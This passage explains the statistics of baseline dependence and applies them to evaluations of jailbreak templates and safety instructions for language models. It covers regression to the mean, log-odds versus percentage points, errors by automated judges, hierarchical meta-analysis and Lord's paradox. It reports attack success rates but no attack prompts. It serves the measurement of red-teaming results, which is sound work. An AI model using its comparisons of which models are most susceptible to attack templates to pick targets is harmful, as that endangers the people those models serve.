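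Rohrer and Arslan's *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* illustrates the choice with a simulated company that offers mentoring to keep employees from quitting. Mentoring lowers the quitting rate from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers.

| Measure | Remote workers | On-site workers |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in percentage points | 3.4 | 13.9 |
| Relative reduction | 76% | 30% |
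| Fall in log-odds | 1.46 | 0.59 |

Mentoring reduces resignations more among on-site workers in percentage points, but more among remote workers on the other two measures. Rohrer and Arslan say the right scale depends on the decision. A company that can afford to mentor only one group now, and wants to prevent as many resignations as possible, should mentor the on-site workers. If it expects the high on-site quitting rate to be temporary, the log-odds may be a better guide to where mentoring will help later.

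The same reasoning applies to safety. Imagine a defense that completely cancels the effect of Pal's templates. Out of every 1,000 requests that use a template, it would prevent 590 harmful answers from Qwen2.5-0.5B and 76 from Gemini-2.5-Pro. Put another way, it would have to cover 1.7 requests to prevent one harmful answer from Qwen2.5-0.5B and about 13 to prevent one from Gemini-2.5-Pro. Doctors call this the number needed to treat. An operator who can protect only one of the two should choose Qwen2.5-0.5B if both receive similar numbers of attacks, but Gemini-2.5-Pro if it receives more than about eight times as many. (This treats all harmful answers as equally serious. A more capable model's harmful answers may do more damage.)

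Percentage points also have a mathematical advantage, which *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) calls collapsibility. The change in an overall rate, in points, is the average of the changes in its groups, weighted by their size. The twelve models' harm rates rose by an average of 29.35 points, and their average harm rate rose by the same amount. This does not hold for log-odds. If every model's log-odds rose by exactly 2.17, the log-odds of the average harm rate would rise by only 1.96.

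This matters even when we study one model at a time, because a harm rate is an average over requests. Suppose two models both have a 10% harm rate. One has a 10% chance of giving a harmful answer to every request, while the other has a 1% chance on half of the requests and a 19% chance on the rest. If an intervention raises both models' log-odds by 2.17 on every request, the first model's harm rate rises to 49%, but the second's rises to only 38%, an increase of 1.69 in its overall log-odds. So equal shifts in log-odds are a useful null hypothesis for overall harm rates, but a modest departure from them could simply reflect how each model's risk is spread across requests.

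### What a judge's mistakes do to a low harm rate

Log-odds have a practical weakness too. Near zero, they are very sensitive to mistakes by the judge, which in Pal's study was a program. Its sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that it labels harmful, and its false-positive rate is the share of safe answers that it wrongly labels harmful. If the true harm rate is p, then on average

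observed rate = sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1 - p).

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (observed rate - false-positive rate) / (sensitivity - false-positive rate).

Pal did not know the judge's error rates on these answers, so the corrected figures assume a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. For Qwen2.5-72B, the correction works out as follows:

plain requests: (1.8 - 1) / (90 - 1) = 0.90%

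with templates: (12.6 - 1) / (90 - 1) = 13.0%

The rise in percentage points barely changes, from 10.8 to 12.1. But the rise in log-odds goes from 2.06 to 2.80, so the templates multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by about 16 instead of 8. The judge labeled about seven of the 400 plain answers harmful, and with a false-positive rate of 1%, about four of those would be false alarms.

The rise in log-odds depends heavily on the assumed false-positive rate. It would be 2.36 at a rate of 0.5% and 3.74 at 1.5%. At 1.8%, false positives would account for every answer labeled harmful in the baseline, so the rise could not be calculated. Judges of this type had a false-positive rate of about 12% on their own validation set, though Pal reasonably expects a plain refusal to be much easier to label than a borderline answer.

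After the correction, the average rise in log-odds is 2.59 for the small models and 2.56 for the large ones, so the gap between them falls from 0.33 to 0.03. The correlation between baseline and log-odds shift falls from 0.62 to 0.16. False alarms had inflated the lowest baselines by the largest proportion, which made the safest models' log-odds seem to rise less than they did. The correlation between baseline and the rise in percentage points stays at 0.92 because the correction multiplies every model's rise by the same factor, 1/0.89.

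All of this assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates for every model, which is unlikely here. One person rechecked about 80 answers per model, and Pal measured that person's agreement with the judge using Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.91 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 0.71 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Across the twelve models, the correlation between kappa and the harm rate under templates was -0.96.

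Kappa also depends on how common harmful answers are, even when the judge's error rates stay the same. At the assumed error rates, and if half of the rechecked answers came from each test, kappa would be about 0.86 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 0.90 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The measured kappa is instead higher for Gemini-2.5-Pro, so the judge probably made more mistakes on the less safe models.

Confused answers may be one reason. With templates, 31% of Qwen2.5-0.5B's answers were neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance, compared with 0.6% of Gemini-2.5-Pro's. As a stress test, Pal assumed that the judge had wrongly counted all such answers as harmful and subtracted them. Harm rates still differed, averaging about 40% for the small models other than Phi-3.5-mini and about 16% for the large models.

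Recalculated from the reduced rates, the log-odds shifts average 1.50 for the small models and 1.87 for the large ones, so the large models now seem more affected. The stress test is deliberately harsh, and it leaves the plain harm rates unchanged because Pal counted confused answers only under templates. Still, plausible assumptions about the judge can produce a gap in either direction or none. In percentage points, the small models' harm rates rise more under all of these assumptions.

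### When attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity.

Judge error can violate the second condition even when the judge is equally accurate on both systems. In their example, two systems each give harmful answers to half of the attacks, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Yet the measured rates of harmful answers are 46% and 60%, because the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second system.

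The formula for the observed rate also shows what happens to a change. If the judge's error rates for a model stay the same before and after an intervention,

measured change = (sensitivity - false-positive rate) × true change.

In the example, the difference between sensitivity and false-positive rate is 60 points for both systems. If an intervention cut each system's true harm rate from 50% to 25%, the measured rates would fall by 15 points each, to 31% and 45%. The changes in points would be comparable even though the measured levels are not, but the measured relative reductions would differ, at 33% and 25%. If the intervention changes the judge's error rates, the formula no longer applies. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system. For a study of an intervention, that should mean reporting it separately with and without the intervention.

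Their main example of incoherence is an earlier study that compared two attack methods and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the method with the higher rate, the study collected 392 answers to each request, picked the one that looked most harmful, and counted a success if the judge agreed. For the other, it collected one answer. A request with a 1% chance of a harmful answer on each attempt has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 attempts, so the two figures are weak evidence of which method is better.

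Counting whether at least one of many attempts produces a harmful answer can also hide a gain. If a safety instruction halves the chance of a harmful answer from 2% to 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one in 392 attempts falls from 99.96% to 98%. The instruction looks almost useless when measured by this drop of about 2 percentage points, but the log-odds change by 4.0, compared with 0.70 for a single attempt. Because the number of attempts affects how large a gain looks, comparing gains across models requires giving each model the same number of attempts.

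The choice of requests can also distort the measured harm rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political category, they judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case. If a fifth of the requests in a test are harmless and the judge counts every helpful answer as a successful attack, a model that behaves perfectly will have a measured harm rate of 20%. A safety instruction could then lower that rate only by making the model refuse requests it should answer.

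Pal's study meets the first condition better than many, because every model received the same requests in the same templates. But the small models ran locally in a compressed form, the large ones ran on commercial services, and the settings that control randomness varied. Each model's two tests shared a setup, so these differences matter less for the rise in its harm rate than for the harm rate itself, though they could still affect how strongly it responds to the templates. Pal notes that the decisive check would be to run one model both ways, which the study did not do.

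## Clinical trials: does treatment help more where untreated patients fare worse?

Pal's study gives two harm rates for each language model, one for plain requests and one for the same requests inside attack templates. Medical researchers have worked with data in this form for decades. In a clinical trial, one group receives a treatment and a control group receives a placebo or ordinary care, and researchers count the patients in each group who have a bad outcome, such as a heart attack. A meta-analysis combines many trials of similar treatments. Each trial corresponds to an AI model, the control group's rate to the baseline, and the treatment effect to the gain. Doctors want to know whether a treatment helps more in trials where the control patients did worse, but the simplest way to check is biased toward finding that it does.

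### One unlucky control group, two errors

That simple check is to plot each trial's treatment effect against its control-group rate and fit a line. But the control group's results affect both numbers. Suppose a trial has 15 patients in each group and the true risk without treatment is 40%, so we expect six control patients to have the bad outcome. If six do, and three treated patients do, the odds ratio comparing treated with control patients is 0.38. If nine control patients have the outcome by chance, the control-group rate rises to 60% and the odds ratio falls to 0.17. Chance has then made the treatment look more effective in a trial whose patients also look higher-risk.

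When both quantities are in log-odds, a treatment with the same odds ratio everywhere produces an expected slope of R - 1, as in the blood-pressure example. Here, R is the reliability of the control groups' log-odds.

Sharp, Thompson and Altman (1996) discuss two alternative plots in *The relation between treatment benefit and underlying risk in meta-analysis*. One puts the average of the two groups' rates on the horizontal axis, which is Oldham's method applied to trials. It is valid only if the true treatment effect doesn't vary between trials, which is an odd assumption in a study of how the effect varies. The other plots the treated group's rate against the control group's, but noise still flattens the fitted line, which makes the treatment appear to work better at high risk.

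### Thirteen trials of drugs to delay labor

In 1992, Brand and Kragt examined 14 trials of beta-mimetics, drugs that doctors gave to pregnant women at high risk of preterm birth. One trial had no preterm births in either group, which leaves 13.

| Trial | Early births, treated | Early births, control | Rate, treated | Rate, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howard | 2 of 15 | 2 of 18 | 13% | 11% |
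| Larsen (first) | 11 of 131 | 6 of 45 | 8% | 13% |
| Hobel | 2 of 16 | 3 of 15 | 13% | 20% |
| Calder | 4 of 37 | 9 of 39 | 11% | 23% |
| Scommegna | 1 of 15 | 5 of 17 | 7% | 29% |
| Larsen (second) | 5 of 49 | 16 of 50 | 10% | 32% |
| Christensen | 0 of 14 | 6 of 16 | 0% | 38% |
| Leveno | 15 of 54 | 25 of 52 | 28% | 48% |
| Wesselius | 6 of 33 | 15 of 30 | 18% | 50% |
| Cotton | 6 of 19 | 11 of 19 | 32% | 58% |
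| Barden | 0 of 12 | 8 of 13 | 0% | 62% |
| Ingemarsson | 0 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 0% | 67% |
| Spellacy | 6 of 14 | 11 of 15 | 43% | 73% |

Brand and Kragt fitted a line that gave more weight to the more precise trials:

log odds ratio = -0.31 - 2.18 × control-group rate.

According to this line, the drugs cut the odds of an early birth by 53% where the control-group rate was 20%, and by 80% where it was 60%. The slope was statistically significant (p = 0.03), and it remains significant when the control-group rate is in log-odds (slope -0.44, 95% interval -0.86 to -0.01).

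Many of these control groups were tiny, though. With the trials weighted as in the regression, chance accounts for about a quarter of the variance in the control groups' log-odds. Chance alone would therefore give a slope of about -0.25, and Blomqvist's correction changes the slope from -0.44 to about -0.25. This calculation is rough because it uses one average error for trials of very different sizes. A hierarchical model uses each trial's own error.

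### The hierarchical model

A hierarchical model estimates each trial's true risk and true treatment effect together, allowing for noise in both. In the lines below, "~" means "is a random draw from".

control events ~ Binomial(number of control patients, p)

treated events ~ Binomial(number of treated patients, q)

log-odds of p = u

log-odds of q = u + d

d = α + β × u + e, with e ~ Normal(0, τ²)

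u ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

Each trial has its own p, q, u, d and e, while α, β, τ, μ and σ are the same for all trials.

The two binomial lines describe the noise. A trial's counts differ only by chance from what its true risks, p and q, predict. Small trials automatically get less weight. The model can also handle a count of zero, which has no finite log-odds, because it uses the count directly and assumes that the true risk is above zero.

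The next two lines define u as the true log-odds of the outcome without treatment and d as the true treatment effect, the log odds ratio. The answer is β in the fifth line, which is the baseline dependence in log-odds. The term e lets trials with the same underlying risk have different effects. One early version of the method left out e, and so assumed that baseline risk explains every real difference in effect between trials.

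Most of the correction comes from the last line, which treats the true baselines as a sample from a bell curve. As a result, the model moves extreme control-group rates toward the average, with the strongest adjustment for the smallest trials. Spellacy's rate of 73% comes from only 15 women and is probably too high.

Thompson and Smith (1997), in *Investigating underlying risk as a source of heterogeneity in meta-analysis*, gave each trial's baseline a separate and almost flat prior distribution. This treats nearly any value as equally plausible, so it does not pull the noisy baselines together. In letters under the same title, Van Houwelingen, Senn and colleagues (1999) showed that this approach does not remove the bias. A slope is a covariance divided by the variance of the baselines, and without that pull the variance stays too large. The results for the early-labor trials support this.

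| Method | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted regression | -0.44 | -0.86 to -0.01 |
| Hierarchical model, flat prior for each baseline | -0.58 | -1.20 to -0.05 |
| Hierarchical model, as written above | -0.25 | -1.12 to 0.60 |
| Same, with baselines in two clusters | -0.30 | -1.14 to 0.77 |
| Same, with approximate errors | -0.26 | -0.90 to 0.38 |

The flat prior gives an even steeper slope than the regression it was meant to improve on. The other three versions give slopes of roughly -0.25 to -0.30, and their intervals all include both zero and -0.44. The data from these thirteen small trials are compatible with Brand and Kragt's claim, with a constant odds ratio, and even with a fairly strong relation in the opposite direction.

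Critics have objected to assuming that baselines follow a bell curve, because they might fall into two groups, such as trials of high-risk and low-risk patients. Allowing for two groups barely changed the result here. *Modelling the effect of baseline risk in meta-analysis* (Ghidey, Stijnen and van Houwelingen, 2013) reviews methods that need no assumption about the shape of the distribution. AI models might well form two groups, one with safety training and one without, so it's worth trying both a single bell curve and two groups.

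A shortage of trials is harder to fix. With only a handful of trials, the model can't estimate σ well, and σ determines how strongly to correct. *Incorporating adjustments for variability in control group response rates in network meta-analysis* suggests that adjusting for baseline risk is most useful with more than about five trials and a good spread of control-group rates. The early-labor example met both conditions, with thirteen trials, and its interval was still 1.7 wide. Many AI comparisons include fewer than ten models.

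The two binomial lines assume that errors in the two groups are independent, which is reasonable when the groups contain different patients. But an AI model usually answers the same prompts with and without the intervention, so the two runs share some of their random error. The hierarchical model would treat this shared error as independent and correct too much, unless researchers add a term for the prompts.

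### Patterns that survive the correction

The correction does not always remove the pattern. In 1993, Davey Smith and colleagues reported that, across 33 trials, lowering cholesterol did more to prevent death where the risk of fatal heart disease was higher. A hierarchical model reduces the slope from -0.11 to -0.08, and the interval, -0.18 to 0.01, now includes zero.

Two years later, Hoes and colleagues reported the same kind of pattern in 12 trials of drugs for mildly or moderately raised blood pressure. They concluded that the drugs might not help, and could even increase deaths, where fewer than about 6 in 1,000 untreated patients died each year. Egger and Davey Smith called the analysis misleading because noise had flattened the line relating treated to control death rates. Their criticism of the method was fair, but these trials were large enough that the noise made little difference.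 With both rates as logarithms, correcting for noise raised the slope only from 0.64 to 0.68, with an interval of 0.42 to 0.95. A slope of 1 would mean that the relative effect was the same at every risk. The break-even point, the control death rate at which the drugs neither reduce nor increase deaths, moved only from about 6 to 5.6 per 1,000 patients a year. Its interval runs from 1.5 to 9.5, which is too wide for a doctor to use in deciding which patients to leave untreated.

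Trials of the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis show a clearer pattern, and most of them were even larger. The metafor Package's *van Houwelingen et al. (2002)*, a page of documentation for a statistics program, reproduces a published analysis of 13 trials. Chance accounts for only about 2% of the variance in the unvaccinated groups' log-odds, so noise alone would give a slope of about -0.02. When the vaccine's effect is plotted against baseline log-odds, the corrected slope is -0.27, with an interval of -0.44 to -0.10. (The page gives a slope of 0.73 for vaccinated on unvaccinated log-odds, which is the same result plus 1.) On the fitted line, the vaccine cuts the odds of tuberculosis by about 73% where 12% of unvaccinated people got the disease, but by only 20% where 0.25% did.

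The vaccine's effect really does vary with baseline risk, but baseline risk may not be the cause. The vaccine worked better farther from the equator, and latitude accounts for almost 99% of the variation in its true effect. Trials farther from the equator also tended to have higher rates of tuberculosis. With latitude in the model, the printed estimates imply a slope on baseline risk of +0.02, which leaves nothing for baseline risk to explain. Thirteen trials can't prove that latitude, or something that varies with it, is the real reason. Statisticians are still developing ways to study baseline risk and other characteristics together, as in *Modeling the Role of Baseline Risk and Additional Study‐Level Covariates in Meta‐Analysis* (2025). In a comparison of AI models, safety training could confound the results in the same way. If models without safety training have high harm rates and also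 respond more strongly to an instruction, the harm rate will predict the gain, but it would be a poor guide to a trained model whose harm rate is high for some other reason.

The steepest slope comes from Dias, Sutton and colleagues (2011), in *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 3*, guidance for the British institute that evaluates treatments. They analyzed 12 trials of six drugs for rheumatoid arthritis, where the outcome was a good one, a 50% improvement in symptoms. The log odds ratio had a slope of -0.95 on the true control-group log-odds, with an interval of -1.10 to -0.70. A slope so close to -1 means the treated patients' results hardly depended on the control patients' results. In 11 of the 12 trials, between 31% and 55% of treated patients improved, whether the rate in the control group was 0% or 29%. In five control groups, five or fewer patients improved, so the baselines were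 noisy, but noise alone would give a slope of only about -0.4.

Dias and colleagues used the same slope for all six drugs, which let them estimate how one drug, rituximab, would perform at baselines where nobody had tested it. They estimated that rituximab would do harm wherever more than 15% of control patients improve. They call this result perhaps implausible, and it rests on a single trial with 40 patients in each group. Someone comparing several safety instructions, some of them tested on only one model, would be tempted to assume a shared slope too.

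### A survey of 115 meta-analyses

We can't tell from individual examples how common real baseline dependence is. *An empirical study of the effect of the control rate as a predictor of treatment efficacy* (Schmid, Lau and colleagues, 1998) applied a hierarchical model to 115 meta-analyses from many areas of medicine. It counted the relation between control rate and treatment effect as significant if the slope was more than two standard errors from zero.

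| Measure of treatment effect | Meta-analyses with a significant relation |
|---|---|
| Difference in risk | 31% |
| Risk ratio | 13% |
| Odds ratio | 14% |

About 5% of meta-analyses would show a significant relation by chance, so the relation is real in some fields whichever of the three scales is used. But it is more than twice as common for risk differences, which depend on the baseline even when the odds ratio is constant, as *Accounting for Heterogeneity in Relative Treatment Effects for Use in Cost-Effectiveness Models* points out. Schmid and colleagues also found that ordinary weighted regression gave about twice as many significant results as the hierarchical model. Significant relations were more common in meta-analyses with ten or more trials, which suggests that smaller meta-analyses missed some relations.

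The result was similar in a much larger set of 27,692 meta-analyses from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. Relative effects differed significantly between low-risk and high-risk trials in 12% to 25% of them, depending on the method. But some of those differences are probably artifacts, because sorting trials by their observed control-group rates puts trials whose control groups fared badly by chance into the high-risk category.

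Researchers still run such regressions. *Coronary collateral circulation and mortality in ST-elevation myocardial infarction undergoing primary PCI*, a 2026 meta-analysis of heart attack patients, found that the control group's event rate predicted the effect size (p = 0.038). Ordinary meta-regression ignores the error in the control-group rates. If this regression did too, a p-value so close to 0.05 is weak evidence.

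### What a control arm adds within one trial

So far, each trial has contributed a single data point. Researchers can also test within a trial whether patients who started out worse benefited more. The control group, which is a source of bias in comparisons across trials, is helpful here.

Suppose researchers measure everyone's blood pressure, assign people at random to a drug or a placebo, and measure again. Regression to the mean affects both groups equally, because their first readings are equally noisy. If β₁ is the true baseline dependence of change in the treated group and β₀ is the same quantity in the control group, the expected crude slopes are

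treated: β₁R - (1 - R)

control: β₀R - (1 - R)

and the difference between them is (β₁ - β₀)R. The noise term cancels. We can therefore test whether the drug's effect depends on the baseline without knowing R, by testing whether the two slopes differ. With R at 0.69, a drug that lowers everyone's pressure by the same amount gives a slope of about -0.31 in both groups, assuming the untreated patients' true pressures stay the same. If the treated group's slope were -0.45 instead, the difference would be -0.14, and dividing by R would give a true dependence of about -0.20.

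A control group matters even more when researchers choose participants for their high scores. Beggs, Briscoe and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention differential effects and regression to the mean*, simulated weight-loss programs that accept only people with a body mass index of at least 30. In one scenario, the program lowered the index by 4.4 on average, and heavier people did not tend to lose more. Participants' average index fell by 5.3, from 32.9 to 27.6, so regression to the mean accounted for about 0.9 points of the apparent benefit.

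Selection also made Oldham's method unreliable. Everyone starts above the cutoff, but by follow-up some people have drifted back below it and the scores have spread out. Oldham's correlation was +0.38 when it should have been zero, and the test gave a false positive in every simulated program. In another scenario, heavier people did lose more. Oldham's correlation was -0.39 in the full population but +0.13 among participants, so the method gave the wrong direction.

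Comparing the program with an untreated group chosen by the same cutoff brought false positives back to between 5% and 7% and detected the real effect at least 98% of the time, but it could not recover the size of the correlation. The control group did more to fix the problem than the choice of method. Even the crude correlation of change with baseline, which Beggs and colleagues reject as always inappropriate, gave false positives only 5.0% of the time and found the real effect 94% of the time when it was compared between the two groups.

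This kind of selection also distorts the crude slope less than it distorts Oldham's correlation. In these simulations, the slope of follow-up on baseline is 0.85 both in the whole untreated population and among those above the cutoff, because selecting people by their baseline doesn't change that slope. Researchers can still test the crude slope against R - 1, but they must estimate R from the whole population because the participants' baselines vary less.

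Safety researchers face the same problem if they try an instruction only on models that did badly on a benchmark. Their control arm is another run of the same models without the instruction. Random assignment is unnecessary because a model, unlike a patient, can be in both arms at once. However, a control arm does not remove ceiling effects.

### Antidepressants and severe depression

A pattern across trials may not hold among the patients within each trial. The best-known example concerns antidepressants. Trials usually measure depression with the Hamilton scale, on which a higher score means more severe symptoms. In *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, Kirsch, Deacon and colleagues (2008) collected the published and unpublished trials that companies had submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration to license four antidepressants, and tested whether the drugs helped more in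 trials whose patients started out more depressed.

*Effectiveness of antidepressants* (2008) summarizes trials in which the drugs' advantage over placebo was generally small but grew with patients' average depression score at the start. The advantage reached 3 points, which Kirsch and colleagues took as the smallest difference that matters to patients, only in trials where the average starting score exceeded 28. Even in those trials, the advantage grew because patients on placebo improved less, not because patients on the drugs improved more.

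Noise in the starting scores is an unlikely explanation. It affects the measured improvement in both groups, and if the horizontal axis shows the average over all patients in a trial, it has no systematic effect on the difference between the groups. A more serious concern is that trials with very depressed patients may differ in other ways, such as the drug, dose or length of treatment. Patients were randomly assigned to treatments within each trial, but not to the trials themselves. Dias and colleagues therefore describe any study of such characteristics as observational, even when all the data come from randomized trials.

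The result also depended on the analysis. *No role for initial severity on the efficacy of antidepressants* (Fountoulakis, Veroniki and colleagues, 2013) applied several statistical models to the same data and reached the opposite conclusion.

Records of individual patients allow a better test, because researchers can compare mildly and severely depressed people within the same trial. Fournier and colleagues did this and found that the drugs worked substantially better than placebo in patients who scored 23 or higher. *Guidelines for the pharmacological acute treatment of major depression* (2019) reviewed 11 analyses of this kind and reported that more recent and larger ones had refuted that finding. Most found an advantage of less than 3 points even in severe depression, and one found placebo slightly better for the most severely depressed patients. An advantage below 3 points may be too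 small to matter, but it could still depend on the baseline, for instance by growing from 1 point to 2.5 as severity increases.

*Item-based analysis of the effects of duloxetine in depression* (2019) directly tested whether duloxetine's advantage depends on how severe the depression is at the start. The advantage grew by 0.10 points for each extra point of starting severity (standard error 0.07, p = 0.11). The difference in benefit between patients who start 10 points apart could therefore be anywhere from about -0.4 to 2.4 points.

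The study then split the scale into six core symptoms, such as depressed mood, and 11 others. The drug's advantage grew by only 0.02 points per point of severity on the core symptoms, and by 0.08 on the others (p = 0.02). The most severely depressed patients scored 63% higher than the least severe on the core symptoms but 139% higher on the others. The least severe patients had few of those other symptoms, so a drug had little room to reduce them. This difference in room for improvement could explain much of the growth in the drug's advantage on the total score, even if the drug acts on the core symptoms equally well at every severity.

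*A systematic review and network meta-analysis of psychological, psychosocial, pharmacological, physical* (2024) disagreed with one large patient-level analysis about less severe depression, but agreed with an older one in which the benefit grew with severity. It suggests that different definitions may explain the disagreement. The review counted scores below 16 as less severe, while the large analysis used a cutoff of 19 and also looked at the core symptoms separately.

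### Across models and across prompts

An AI model corresponds to a trial, and its prompts correspond to the patients. An instruction may help less safe models more without helping more on the prompts that each model handles worst. The table below illustrates this with three invented models. Each cell gives the harm rate before and after adding the instruction, and each model received equal numbers of mild and persuasive requests.

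| Model | Mild requests | Persuasive requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% to 4% | 30% to 28% | 20% to 16% |
| B | 30% to 18% | 50% to 44% | 40% to 31% |
| C | 50% to 32% | 70% to 60% | 60% to 46% |

The instruction prevents more harm in models with higher baseline harm rates, with gains of 4, 9 and 14 points. But within every model, it prevents less harm on the persuasive requests, which have the higher harm rate. An operator who saw only the last column might rely on the instruction to stop the most dangerous requests, where it prevents the least harm.

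Dias and colleagues describe how to estimate both relations at once by splitting each patient's baseline characteristic into the trial average and the patient's difference from that average. For the invented models, this method gives the gain a slope of +0.25 on the model's average harm rate and -0.30 on the difference from that average. A single line fitted to all six pairs of rates has a slope of +0.10, which describes neither relation.

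Researchers can tell the mild requests in this example from the persuasive ones by their wording, before any testing. If they instead sort prompts by how often a model failed on them, they need to measure the baseline in a fresh run.

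## Lord's paradox: two groups that start at different levels

Comparisons of AI models often involve two groups, such as models with and without safety training. If the groups start at different levels, two standard analyses of the same scores can give different answers about which group gained more. The psychometrician Frederic Lord described the problem in 1967 with a story about students' weights, which Pearl (2016) quotes at length in *Lord's Paradox Revisited*.

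### The dietician and the two statisticians

A university wants to know how the food in its dining halls affects students, and whether it affects men and women differently. It weighs every student in September and again in June. Two statisticians then analyze the weights independently.

One statistician compares the averages. The women's average weight is the same in June as in September, and so is the men's. The spread of weights within each sex is also unchanged, although many individual students have gained or lost a good deal. This statistician sees no evidence that the food had any effect, or that its effect differed between the sexes.

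The other statistician uses analysis of covariance, which fits a line relating June weight to September weight in each group and compares the heights of the lines. The lines have the same slope, but the men's line is clearly higher, which means that men weigh more in June than women who weighed the same in September. This statistician concludes that the men gained significantly more, after allowing for starting weight.

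Both statisticians describe the data correctly, so the dietician's conclusion would depend on which one she had hired. Lord thought that no statistical method could reliably adjust for preexisting differences between groups. Yet in *Elementary Models for Measuring Change* (1962), which also used body weight as an example, he had advised holding initial weight constant when looking for variables associated with weight gain, as the statistician who adjusts for September weight does.

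### The size of the discrepancy

Let b be the slope of follow-up on baseline within each group. If a group's average stays at m, its line passes through the point where baseline and follow-up both equal m:

follow-up = m + b × (baseline - m) = (1 - b) × m + b × baseline.

At any baseline, the last term is the same for both groups, so the gap between the lines is (1 - b) times the difference between the group averages.

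Lord gave no numbers, but suppose the men average 75 kg, the women average 60 kg, and b is 0.8. The men's line is then (1 − 0.8) × 15 = 3 kg higher. Students tend to drift toward the average for their own sex, so a man who weighs 60 kg in September will weigh about 63 kg in June, and a woman who weighs 75 kg will weigh about 72 kg. Men gain 3 kg more on average than women who start at the same weight, but the average man and the average woman start at different weights, and neither gains anything.

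If the group averages do change, the same algebra gives

adjusted difference = difference in average gains + (1 - b) × baseline gap.

The two analyses agree only if the groups start at the same level or b is 1. The choice between them often matters in practice. Xiao, Higgins and Kasim (2019), in *An Empirical Unraveling of Lord's Paradox*, examined 50 effect estimates from 34 large educational interventions and found that adjustment changed their size.

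Suppose that a family of safety-trained models refuses 90% of harmful requests on average, and an untrained family refuses 60%. Researchers add an instruction that has no effect, so neither average changes, and b is 0.7 in both families. Adjusting for baseline gives a false difference of (1 − 0.7) × 30 = 9 points in favor of the trained family. The table shows this difference for two models, one from each family, that both scored 75% on the first test.

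| | Safety-trained model | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Family average on both tests | 90% | 60% |
| Measured baseline | 75% | 75% |
| Expected follow-up | 79.5% | 70.5% |
| Expected gain | +4.5 | -4.5 |

The regression would therefore falsely suggest that the less safe models within each family gain more, by 0.3 points for each point of difference in baseline, but that the safer family gains more than the other.

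Noise in the baseline alone could produce a slope of 0.7. With 100 requests per model, this would happen if the measured refusal rates had a standard deviation of about 5.5 points in the trained family and 9 in the untrained one. Few models in either family would then score near 75%, so the comparison would depend on extending both lines to where there is little data.

If noise is the cause, the two models in the table differed in safety before anyone added the instruction, even though both scored 75%. Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, point out that the same measured score implies a different true level depending on the group. They advise moving each baseline toward the average of its own group before adjusting. With a reliability of 0.7, the trained model's baseline becomes 79.5% and the untrained model's becomes 70.5%, a difference of 9 points. Moving both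 scores toward the overall average of 75% would not change them, so the false difference in the instruction's effect would remain. For the same reason, a hierarchical model needs a separate average baseline for each family.

Cronbach and Furby call their correction only a palliative, because the groups may differ in ways that the baseline doesn't measure. If b is below 1 because of real changes, such as students gaining or losing weight, the discrepancy remains even after the correction.

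### What the data leave out

O'Connor (1973), in *Unraveling Lord's Paradox*, traced the disagreement to assumptions about what would have happened under different circumstances. A decade later, Holland and Rubin formalized this argument in *On Lord's Paradox ANCOVA*. Lord's two statisticians both describe the data correctly, but their conclusions about the diet's effect are neither correct nor incorrect without an added assumption about what the students would have weighed on a different diet.

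Comparing average gains gives the right answer if, on the other diet, each student's weight would have been the same in June as in September. Adjustment gives the right answer if June weights on the other diet would have followed a single line with slope b for both sexes. The university has no data on another diet, so it can't test either assumption. Senn (2022) also argues in *Lauding Lord* that studying the effect of a diet requires some sort of control.

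For a safety instruction, researchers can get the missing data by running each model again without the instruction. In the invented example, the second run would again average 90% and 60%, and the scores would again follow two lines 9 points apart. Adjustment requires a single line, so the correct method here is to compare average gains, which shows that the instruction did nothing.

Because all of Lord's students ate the same food, Pearl asks how sex, rather than diet, affects weight gain. Sex affects June weight through September weight and may also affect it by other routes. Both statisticians are right because they estimate different effects. Comparing average gains estimates the total effect of sex on weight gain, which is zero. Adjusting for September weight estimates the direct effect, the part that does not pass through September weight. In Pearl's linear version, the direct effect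 equals (1 - b) times the starting gap, and an equal and opposite effect through September weight cancels it.

In Wainer and Brown's version, the two groups are students in two dining halls with different diets. Heavier students tend to choose one of the halls, so weight influences which group a student joins, though the numbers can be identical to Lord's. Pearl concludes that only adjustment is correct here, provided that nothing unmeasured affects both the choice of hall and later weight. Wainer and Brown thought that each statistician was relying on a different untestable assumption. Either way, researchers can't choose the right analysis from the numbers alone, because the choice depends on how the groups came to differ.

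A similar situation arises if a company adds a safety prompt only to AI models that scored badly on an internal test. Because of regression to the mean, comparing average gains will make even a useless prompt look effective. Adjusting for the score the company used to choose the models removes this bias, as long as scores on the two tests have a straight-line relationship.

Not everyone accepts Pearl's account of the original story. In *Lord's Paradox*, Shiffrin says the natural reading is that the students' weights were fluctuating and neither group was gaining or losing. Shiffrin thinks Lord meant to show how misusing analysis of covariance can lead to absurd conclusions. *Addendum on Lord's Paradox* (2026) builds on Shiffrin's work to argue that a causal model can explain the paradox, but that Pearl drew the wrong one.

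That objection is persuasive for language models. Taking a test does not change a model, so its baseline score cannot cause its follow-up score. Both reflect the same underlying tendency to refuse. If noise alone explains the slope of 0.7, the 9-point difference is not a direct effect of safety training on how models respond to the instruction.

### Which question a comparison of safety training asks

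Researchers who compare safety-trained with untrained models usually want to know whether an instruction adds more safety to one kind of model than to the other, with the models as they are. The difference in average gains measures this. Adjusting for baseline would remove part of the difference they want to study, because the trained models' high baseline results from their training.

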